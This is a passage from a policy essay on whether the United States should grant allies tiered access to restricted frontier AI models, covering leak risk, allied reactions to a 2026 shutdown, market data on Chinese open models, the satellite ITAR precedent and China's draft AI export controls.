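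Organizations also differ in security, and a spy will look for the most careless. Suppose 149 recipients each have a 0.1% risk of a leak and one has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one leak is about 31%. Removing the careless recipient would cut it to 14%, while removing half of the careful ones would cut it only to 26%. A supplier would do better to find its worst recipient than to shorten the list at random.

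The number of recipients matters most for weights, because the supplier loses control of them at the first leak and later leaks add little harm. With hosted access, the harm also depends on how long each leak lasts. At a 1% annual risk per recipient, 150 recipients would have 1.5 leaks a year on average. If the supplier took two weeks to notice each leak, outsiders would have the model for about 21 days a year in total, which is long enough to find serious flaws in other people's software. The Discord group had Mythos for about two weeks before the story came out. Halving the detection time would reduce the total as much as halving the number of recipients.

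### Safeguards and what they cost

A supplier can check who its users are, record what they ask, and inspect their security. Each measure makes the service more expensive or less pleasant to use.

Anthropic tightened identity checks in February for university accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because fake accounts had been easiest to set up there. Honest users, including foreign ones, now have to prove more about themselves. Collecting their nationality as well could lead to discrimination complaints, as American arms rules did in Canada.

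Logs are the best way to catch a shared account, but they are sensitive. A hospital's requests to Mythos might add up to a list of its unpatched security flaws, which a thief would value more than the login. An allied ministry's questions could show an American company what the ministry was investigating, and the American government could obtain them through a court order. A supplier could keep logs only briefly or let the ally hold the encryption keys, but it would then be slower to notice a leak.

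Someone also has to review the alerts. If 150 organizations had 100 users each, and each user made 50 requests a day, an automatic filter that flagged one request in 1,000 would produce 750 alerts a day. At 15 minutes per alert, that would take about 23 full-time reviewers who know enough about cybersecurity to tell a defender from an attacker.

The American agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful as training data. This is more troubling for allies, because if a supplier wrongly suspected an allied bank, the bank might get worse advice about its defenses without knowing it. A tiered regime could reasonably forbid this for vetted users and require the supplier to openly suspend any it suspects.

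Weights need much stronger protection. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed five security levels, ranked by the attacker each could probably stop. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that the fifth was not yet achievable. It also advised keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. Each guarded facility in an allied country adds to that number, even if it is as secure as the developer's own.

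Auditors would have to visit such a facility, as American embassy staff do to check on exported arms, and they would need to understand computer security as well as physical security. A hosted service needs fewer visits because the supplier can monitor remotely how customers use it.

### Are allies the weak point?

Allies have weaker controls in some respects. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that they often had no equivalent of the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organizations, or of the rule that extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. But allies could generally have restricted advanced chips if they had wanted to. Their willingness to act and their ability to enforce controls also mattered.

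Most known cases began outside allied countries. In the largest chip case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The countries that appear most often as stops on the way to China, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, are not American treaty allies. The US government created another gap when it stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in 2025. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said this let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's newest chips without a license, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

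The distillers mostly reached models through commercial accounts and resellers. After a seven-month investigation with another House committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The American agencies' advisory treats allied nations as partners in addressing the problem and recommends sharing information with them.

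This record is weaker evidence of allies' reliability than it seems, because they have had little to leak. Foreign organizations received Mythos Preview only in 2026, and no public agreement has given an allied government a copy of a frontier model's weights. When allies did hold American secrets during the Cold War, both Americans and people from allied countries leaked them. Klaus Fuchs, who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, and John Walker, an American, both spied for the Soviet Union.

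Restricting allies' access may also protect a lead that won't last. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that this came five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. According to the agencies, Zhipu had distilled GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model, both of which were sold to the public.

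## How does ranking allies affect alliances?

Keeping a model from allies may prevent some leaks, but it also strains the alliances. The June directive put everyone who was not American, from Britons to Russians, in one class, so it is an odd test of how allies would react to tiers. Better evidence comes from September, when Washington openly put itself ahead of Britain, and from the AI diffusion rule, which had put Germany ahead of Poland.

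### Britain

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the shutdown asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (2026). An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical." Awesome Capital's repost of that story, *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), also reports that officials wanted to make the models safe for users worldwide.

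The official was right that if Fable's safeguards didn't work, they were as ineffective in London as in Beijing, and that a repair would help everyone. But the directive let Americans keep using the model, even though the safeguards would have been just as ineffective in the United States.

Allies notice who gets access before them as well as how long they wait. British banks had been waiting for Mythos even before the shutdown. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said their access was "caught up in the process with the US administration," according to Europinion's *Washington Holds the Pen, Mythos Provides the Ink*. The opinion piece emphasized that France, Germany and Italy had begun to receive the model first.

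Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the AI Security Institute also had to wait for access in September, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release tests. The White House reversed the ban in October after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

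*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, measured from the first report of the White House's request to the first report of its reversal. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, so the institute went without the model for at least 40 days. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer assume it will get early access.

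### The European Union

The European Commission first treated the shutdown as a matter of fair trade. Two days after the directive, it warned that such controls should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

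At the G7 summit in Evian, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and AI executives that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europeans could safely use the best models, because their financial systems were interconnected (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). French President Emmanuel Macron discussed options directly with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

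By July the Commission was negotiating with both Anthropic and the U.S. government. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Axios that it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with the company about Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on models, chips and cybersecurity, but Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." The remark suggests that the Commission expected the U.S. government to ask for changes to EU technology law, which American officials had long criticized.

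The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The agency was testing it by September 10, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). American organizations had received Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, so ENISA was one version behind.

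### Other governments and NATO

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the shutdown. He said it could happen to anyone who relied too much on certain models, and that countries would be at fault only if they failed to diversify afterward (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic in March for the Australian AI Safety Institute to take part in joint tests of the company's models. The June directive made that impossible for the two best models. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) urged Canberra to seek an exemption for AUKUS and Five Eyes countries, and a standing promise that Washington would consult allies before any future cutoff. Its only signatory is Alistair Quinn, a trainee psychiatrist, so it is weak evidence of Australian opinion.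 But Washington could grant its modest request for consultation without giving up the power to cut off access.

Some partners without a US defense treaty wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed." At Evian, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access, DW reported.

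Singapore's digital ministry was calmer. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that frontier models were helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses were a small part of demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to buy from several providers. Its assessment suggests that some of the alarm in Europe is excessive, though it is less reassuring for a country whose main worry is cyberattack.

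NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that American control of the best models gave Trump unusual leverage there, although it would barely feature in the official program. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. But only allies that Anthropic and Washington had approved could use Mythos.

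### What a broken promise costs

A sudden cutoff makes later promises of access less valuable, even if the supplier means to keep them. Suppose an allied bank would save $10 million a year by building its defenses around a restricted American model instead of a weaker one it controls. A sudden cutoff would cost it $50 million. If the bank puts the chance of a cutoff at 1% a year, it expects to gain

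$10 million − (0.01 × $50 million) = $9.5 million.

If the bank raises that estimate to 15% after what happened in June, the expected gain falls to $2.5 million. Above 20%, the bank should choose the weaker model. The figures are invented. The American model is equally good in each case, so the expected gain changes only because the bank trusts the supply less.

The United States also has reason to care how its allies are treated, because it wants other countries to buy American AI. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" withdraw the best models showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind its AI export program (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* compares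 the embargo to Washington's handling of the Snowden leaks, and argues that treating allies as adversaries encourages them to treat the United States as one.

### Borders inside the EU and inside companies

Goods, services, money and workers move freely among the EU's 27 members. The AI diffusion rule favored ten members and capped the other 17. Only seven EU members are among the countries reported to have organizations in Project Glasswing, and all seven belong to the favored ten.

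Suppose a German bank runs its security team from Warsaw. If Germany qualifies for a restricted model and Poland does not, the bank must move the team or do without the model. Other companies would then have a reason to put their security teams in Germany, and Poland would lose jobs because of an American list. The model also wouldn't make the bank much safer if attackers could enter its network through an office that lacked access.

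Tiers can also divide EU governments. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a favored country could make its own deal and would gain little by pushing for the others to get access. Giving the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, avoids some of this division because the agency serves all 27 members and can tell them about the flaws it finds.

Nationality rules similarly divide employees within a company. The June directive could have kept Anthropic's staff in Canada and Britain from using the models, according to a New York Times report cited by DW. The table shows how three rules, the third of them hypothetical, would treat four engineers at one approved American company.

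| Engineer | June 12 directive, as written | June 26 approval | A tier for Five Eyes citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian in Ohio | No | Yes | Yes |
| Briton in London | No | Probably | Yes |
| Indian in London | No | Probably | No |

Under the third rule, two engineers at neighboring desks in London, one of them Indian, could not work on the same problem with the same tool. The Indian engineer might also have a discrimination complaint, as dual nationals did in Canada. Basing tiers on employers avoids this, but the supplier then has to trust each employer's vetting.

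### The case for ranking

In June, the Commerce Department had no list of trusted countries or organizations, so it imposed a total ban that applied equally to an Australian hospital and a Chinese military laboratory. A standing ranking would have let it cut off the riskiest foreign users first and keep the rest connected while it investigated. A ranking would not have helped if the flaw was dangerous no matter who exploited it, but the government said it was worried about military intelligence users in countries of concern.

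A published ranking also gives allies a reason to improve their security. Britain, Australia and Canada all changed their export rules to get their arms exemptions. A government can hardly ask its parliament for such changes if it doesn't know what Washington requires.

Without rules, access can depend on favors, so rules most help allies that cannot get a meeting at the White House. Starmer's request failed in June and Narayan's succeeded in October, and no published rule explains the difference. Narayan asked for much less, since the institute only tests models, but a smaller ally without Britain's contacts might not have got even that.

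Ranking also reflects differences in risk, since one careless recipient can add more leak risk than a hundred careful ones. But this mainly supports ranking organizations rather than countries. A country's rank should depend on what its government controls, such as whether it can vet staff, prosecute leaks and stop resale.

Critics usually object that a public ranking insults lower-ranked allies. The Trump administration argued this when it rescinded the diffusion rule. A secret ranking would cause less offense, but allies would still find out whenever a neighbor got a model before they did, as Britain believed had happened in June. The diffusion rule probably caused more resentment than necessary because, unlike License Exception IEC, it gave lower-ranked countries no clear way to move up.

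### Weaponized interdependence

An ally that depends on an American model also has to worry that Washington will use that dependence to win unrelated disputes, such as those over tariffs or military spending. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*.

In "Weaponized Interdependence," Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can exploit it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United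 States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Frontier AI fits the description of the network well. The models that allies most want come from a few American companies, and one letter from the Commerce Department shut off two of them. The logs that hosted models leave also make the panopticon effect possible, though there is no public evidence that Washington has used such logs to spy on an allied government.

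The June shutdown fits the theory less well as an act of coercion. Washington made its demands to Anthropic and asked allies for nothing. Americans also lost access, and a state that wants to coerce others needs a way to spare itself. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the shutdown a knee-jerk response made with the only tool available. He thinks a White House that wanted to coerce allies would have less self-destructive options.

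Later events don't show a clear bargain either. The EU has not publicly given up any part of its AI law in return for Mythos. Britain was still publicly supporting the kind of AI regulation Trump opposes when it regained early access in October. Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, had recently promised to pursue international safety standards.

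But a minister who fears losing access to a model may drop a proposal even if Washington never makes a threat, and the public would never hear of it. Washington has also withheld other kinds of support to get its way, including intelligence for Ukraine in 2025. The United States has shown that it can cut off access to frontier models, though there is no public evidence yet that it has used this power to extract a concession from an ally. Allies still have to plan for that possibility, since a future president could use the power differently.

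### Pax Silica and what allies can offer

The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June while still waiting for Mythos. Pax Silica is meant to make AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips, less dependent on China.

In the negotiations, Europe had more leverage over export controls than over its own access to American technology. France had objected to joining, but Reiners reports that it relented after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology. The main concern was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, then went to Washington to sign. His first request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not get even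 an informal one.

Europe therefore protected something it already had but could not get something new. It may have signed too early to bargain with its signature. But the EU also wants to depend less on Chinese minerals, so a threat to stay out might not have been convincing.

Lithography is probably the strongest source of leverage any ally has, because only ASML can supply the best machines. South Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking equipment give those countries similar importance. But withholding supplies works slowly and hurts the ally that does it. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing chip factories would keep running for some time, and Europe would harm its own company and the supply of chips it needs. Washington, by contrast, can cut off a hosted model in an afternoon. These allies are therefore better placed to ask for access as part of a long-term deal than to retaliate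 in a crisis.

Energy may matter more to Trump than to other presidents. In an interview with Axios, he complained that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially, citing Britain's reluctance to tap the North Sea. AI data centers need a lot of power, so a country with a large surplus has something to offer American companies. Minerals also matter because Washington needs partners to reduce China's control over them.

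Britain's best-known asset is its skill at testing models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its free software. This makes the institute valuable to developers but gives Britain little leverage. Britain can't easily withhold software it has already given away, and in September the White House was willing to delay the institute's tests.

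Parliament could give Britain more bargaining power by requiring tests before a model goes on sale there. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The member wanted the institute to have the power to delay or block a release. The minister preferred to rely on existing regulators, and said Britain should aim to supply "technologies that no one else can live without," especially AI hardware. That plan could take years to give Britain any leverage. In July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to foreign technology "at a whim," according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

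Allies are also customers. Reiners points out that the Trump administration relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Nvidia's Chinese rival, Huawei. By the same reasoning, it should worry about losing Europe. He recommends that Washington guarantee Europeans access to American AI, and notes that the EU and Canada are already looking to bargain together. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would gain if allies moved away from American suppliers, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't."

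## Would access tiers split the world's AI?

Some critics of restricted access expect it to break the world's AI into separate systems. Countries that can't count on American models would adopt Chinese ones or build their own. Over time, countries would use different suppliers, technical standards and safety tests.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) made a version of this argument in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, less than three weeks after the June shutdown. The argument holds only if foreign users lose confidence in American supply, find good enough substitutes, switch to them, and stay with them even after American models become available again. There is good evidence that the substitutes exist, but little evidence that users who switch will stay with them.

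### Confidence before and after June

Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin" after the shutdown, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the shutdown. The advertising may have been a response, but training a model takes longer than a day or two.

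Well before June, governments also wanted "AI sovereignty," roughly the ability to develop, run and govern AI on their own terms. In February, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

Europeans have reasons to hedge that have nothing to do with AI. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) cites Trump's threat to annex Greenland, his ambiguous remarks about NATO's commitments and his suspension of aid to Ukraine. In October 2026 the suspension came to include intelligence such as early warning of ballistic missiles. The following month, the Estonian research institute ICDS (2026) concluded that European allies must be able to use AI in defense, especially advanced models, without the United States. It wants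 them to build an entire European AI ecosystem.

ICDS also found that US and European safety practices were already diverging. The Pentagon increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments emphasize safe and accountable use. Giving every ally access to Mythos would not close that gap.

A split would be awkward for armies that have to fight together. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that whoever defines the alliance's common digital standards will control how its members operate and upgrade their forces. Europeans will stay dependent on the United States if they accept its standards, but systems built to their own standards may not work with American ones.

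### Are the substitutes good enough?

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

A tiered regime gives lower-ranked allies a good reason to switch to open models if it keeps them waiting longer than that lag. The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 after three months, so waiting served it better than switching. But a hospital that wanted Mythos Preview in April and still had nothing eight months later, in December, could by then have downloaded an open model about as capable, such as the Z.ai model that roughly matched Mythos Preview in September at building cyberattack tools.

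Open models also cost much less. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 for comparable benchmark results, according to Fortune (2026). For routine work such as processing documents, many customers would choose the cheaper model even without restrictions on the expensive one.

The savings come with a safety cost, because attackers can strip an open model's safeguards as easily as defenders can.

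### The 61% figure

Graylin and Rosenwasser support their case with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection. Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of usage among the top models there.

The number describes one week in February 2026, almost four months before the shutdown. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reports that the ten most-used models handled 8.7 trillion tokens that week, of which Chinese models handled 5.3 trillion. But OpenRouter's total was about 12.1 trillion, so those Chinese models had

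5.3 ÷ 12.1 ≈ 44%

of all traffic. Less popular Chinese models would add something to that. On the other hand, two developer tools had recently given away the most-used Chinese model for free.

| Period | Chinese share on OpenRouter | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Chinese open models, out of all tokens |
| 2025, at its peak | Nearly 30% | The same |
| February 2026 | 61% | The ten most-used models only |
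| February 2026 | 44% | Chinese models in the top ten, out of all tokens |
| November 2026 | 85% | The nine most-used models only |
| November 2026 | 53% | Chinese models in the top nine, out of all tokens |

The two oldest figures come from ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The November figures are calculated from token counts for the week ending November 22 in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The same calculation for the previous week gives about 61% instead of 53%, so small changes mean little.

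Most of the rise in the Chinese share of all tokens came before the shutdown. The share had grown from almost nothing to 44% by then, and it reached between 53% and 61% by November. Yicai Global also reports that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row, which means their lead began around the start of May. The trend therefore began before the shutdown, though the shutdown may have added to it.

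American companies were switching too. By July, Chinese models handled about 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. That was triple their share in mid-January, and they had overtaken American models in March. These companies had little reason to fear a ban on foreign users, so price is the more likely explanation.

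OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market: requests sent directly to a developer, use through the big cloud companies, consumer apps, and models that organizations run on their own machines. The data would not include an allied bank with an Anthropic contract or a ministry running Qwen on its own servers. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' production use through programming interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which has an interest in open-weight models and so in drawing attention to this concentration.

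Token counts are also a poor measure of value. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models from all countries rose from 31% of tokens to 78% in a year, while closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending. Automated agents, which reread their own work many times to finish one task, sent 79% of tokens in November. The platform's customers mostly bought bulk work from cheap models and paid more for other work.

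Companies can use an open-weight Chinese model without depending on a Chinese company, because anyone can host it, and several providers often compete to serve the same model. A Dutch company could run Kimi K3 on Dutch servers and keep running it even if relations between China and the Netherlands broke down.

### Sovereign AI programs

Governments can also pay for models of their own. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are large language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were made. Seventeen teams built from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half relied at least partly on someone else's model. Singapore's national model, for example, now builds on Qwen.

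The largest European plans predate the shutdown. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. It included €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories," data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit that year with up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research.

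These sums are small next to American spending. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest American cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Britain's £500 million would not pay for one frontier model in 2027, when each is forecast to cost more than $1 billion, and a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new ones.

The money also wouldn't buy complete independence. A European gigafactory would probably run on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American export controls. The European think tank CFG warns that if Europeans build on Chinese models instead, they swap one dependency for another. Still, either dependency is less risky than relying on a hosted American model, which Washington can stop at once. A country cut off from chips or new open models keeps what it already has.

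### Satellites under the ITAR

Whether customers return after finding another supplier is the hardest part to test with AI, because the shutdown was so recent. Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that export restrictions create alternative suppliers that tend to last. Critics of export controls often cite American satellites as the example.

By 1996, the Commerce Department had taken over export control of commercial communications satellites from the State Department. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after liftoff. The satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, took part in the investigation, and a congressional committee later concluded that Loral and another American company, Hughes, had passed on information that helped China improve its rockets. Congress put satellites back on the US Munitions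 List, effective March 15, 1999.

The change affected allies as well as China. American companies needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with customers and insurers, even in NATO countries. A single controlled American part could also delay a foreign satellite, a problem known as the "ITAR taint". Canada's Radarsat-2 was meant to have an American-made body, but after licensing trouble its builder turned to an Italian supplier.

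Alcatel Space, a European manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite without ITAR-controlled parts and marketed it as "ITAR-free." Buyers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets, and China launched one in 2007. Alcatel's market share roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, to more than 20%.

The American share of the satellite market fell, though estimates of how far depend on what they count. One widely quoted estimate for commercial satellites is a fall from 83% before 1999 to about 50% by 2008. The industry's trade association, which counted manufacturing revenue, estimated a drop from roughly 63% to 41%.

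How much of this the ITAR caused is disputed. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders sharply, and in such a small market a few contracts could change market shares substantially. European governments had also supported their own manufacturers long before 1999. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed the ITAR for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. Companies that want a rule changed may overstate its cost, but Radarsat-2 shows that at least some of the losses were real.

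Reform took 15 years. The Defense and State departments advised Congress in 2012 that most commercial communications satellites could safely leave the Munitions List. Congress allowed the change in January 2013. Most commercial satellites and their parts returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, but the ban on sending them to China stayed.

The ITAR-free satellite didn't last long. Some of its American parts turned out to be controlled, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the line in about 2013, blaming its suppliers. American manufacturers' share of world revenue was back above half before the reform took effect, though sales to the US government helped. The European manufacturers stayed in business. So the restrictions probably strengthened rivals, but they did not permanently split the market.

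AI customers can leave a supplier and return more easily than satellite buyers can. A satellite takes years to build and may operate for 15 years, while a developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analyzed the platform's data, found that most models lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month. DeepSeek R1 kept 25% to 35% of its users that long, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%. If those habits hold, many customers who left for a Chinese model would try a better American one.

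Governments have a harder time switching models. Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidized telecom equipment that China supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia came to depend on its telecom network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over it. A country that builds its tax office, schools and data centers around one family of models could have similar trouble. Replacing the model itself may cost nothing, but the country would still have to pay for new software, contracts and staff training.

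### The case against a split

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that tiers would leave most of the world inside the American system. The United States would keep selling chips, cloud services and ordinary models widely, because its companies need foreign revenue to pay for the next generation. It would restrict only the best models, offering them in versions and on terms that vary by partner.

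On this view, allies would stay because their other options are worse. Europe has money and good researchers but lacks an integrated capital market, cheap energy and cloud companies as large as America's. Turning to China would probably leave Europeans more dependent and less able to contest that dependence. The sensible course is to bargain for enforceable access and build independent capacity only where losing access would be intolerable.

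The spending figures support this, since customers still pay a premium for closed models. But the argument assumes that access to models below the frontier is secure, and in June the Commerce Department cut off Fable, a product on general sale. Chicago Policy Review accepts that American leverage lasts only while the capability gap stays large and allies find the terms credible. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) objects to the idea that Europe should give almost anything for access to better models, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies.

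Tiers might also do less damage than the shutdown did. Britain or Japan would have less reason to hedge if a published rule entitled it to early access. But a country in the lowest tier would have more reason to hedge. The AI diffusion rule never took effect, so nobody has seen how countries behave under real tiers.

### The American AI Exports Program

The U.S. government already has a program meant to prevent a split, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. In April 2026, the Commerce Department began inviting consortia to compete for federal support under the program. Their packages range from chips and data centers to models and applications. The administration hopes that countries that build on American technology will also adopt American standards.

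It has also tried to redefine sovereignty as owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. Axios reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, called the push for homegrown systems "synchronized mediocrity" while announcing that 35 countries had signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI. CNAS doubts that foreign governments will accept the American definition, and some signatories are also pursuing independence.

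CNAS suggests that the program should pay for confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without the cloud provider seeing it. It also warns against keeping everything within a country's borders. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the region, and Emirati rules on where data must be stored made it harder to switch services to sites abroad. These measures would protect well against spying and war damage, but they wouldn't help a customer whose supplier has received a letter from the Commerce Department.

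An American open-weight model could keep countries that insist on running their own copy within the American ecosystem. In August, a letter published by Microsoft (2026) called for the United States to build a strong one. CNAS says open models spread American influence but weaken American companies' control and the safeguards against misuse. It recommends offering trusted markets the best closed models, along with rigorously tested open models for countries willing to accept weaker performance in exchange for control. That would also be a form of tiering, though each country could choose its own tier.

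### China's draft export controls

People who predict a split often assume that China will keep giving its models away. On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies had to begin registering certain transfers that day, before the rules were final. Public consultation on the proposal closed on November 15.

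The draft has thresholds that the American framework lacks in public. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, it would restrict a model's core technology if any one of these is true:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure BIS once used for American model weights;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

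Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so the published versions of Kimi and Qwen would stay free to download. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, and it would also be exempt because its weights are already public.

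The controls would also let foreigners keep using hosted Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Beijing would mainly control transfers of ownership or intellectual property and the installation of unpublished models abroad. The June directive did nearly the opposite, cutting off foreign customers who had never held the model weights.

Future open releases are less certain. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that developers may still need permission. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing open models out but is making clear that it can stop them.

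The draft list of restricted technologies also includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the ability most allies want Mythos for. An allied hospital that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. But if it wants a Chinese model that is better at finding flaws, it may have to wait for government permission in China as well.

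## Which access structures are possible, and how do they compare?

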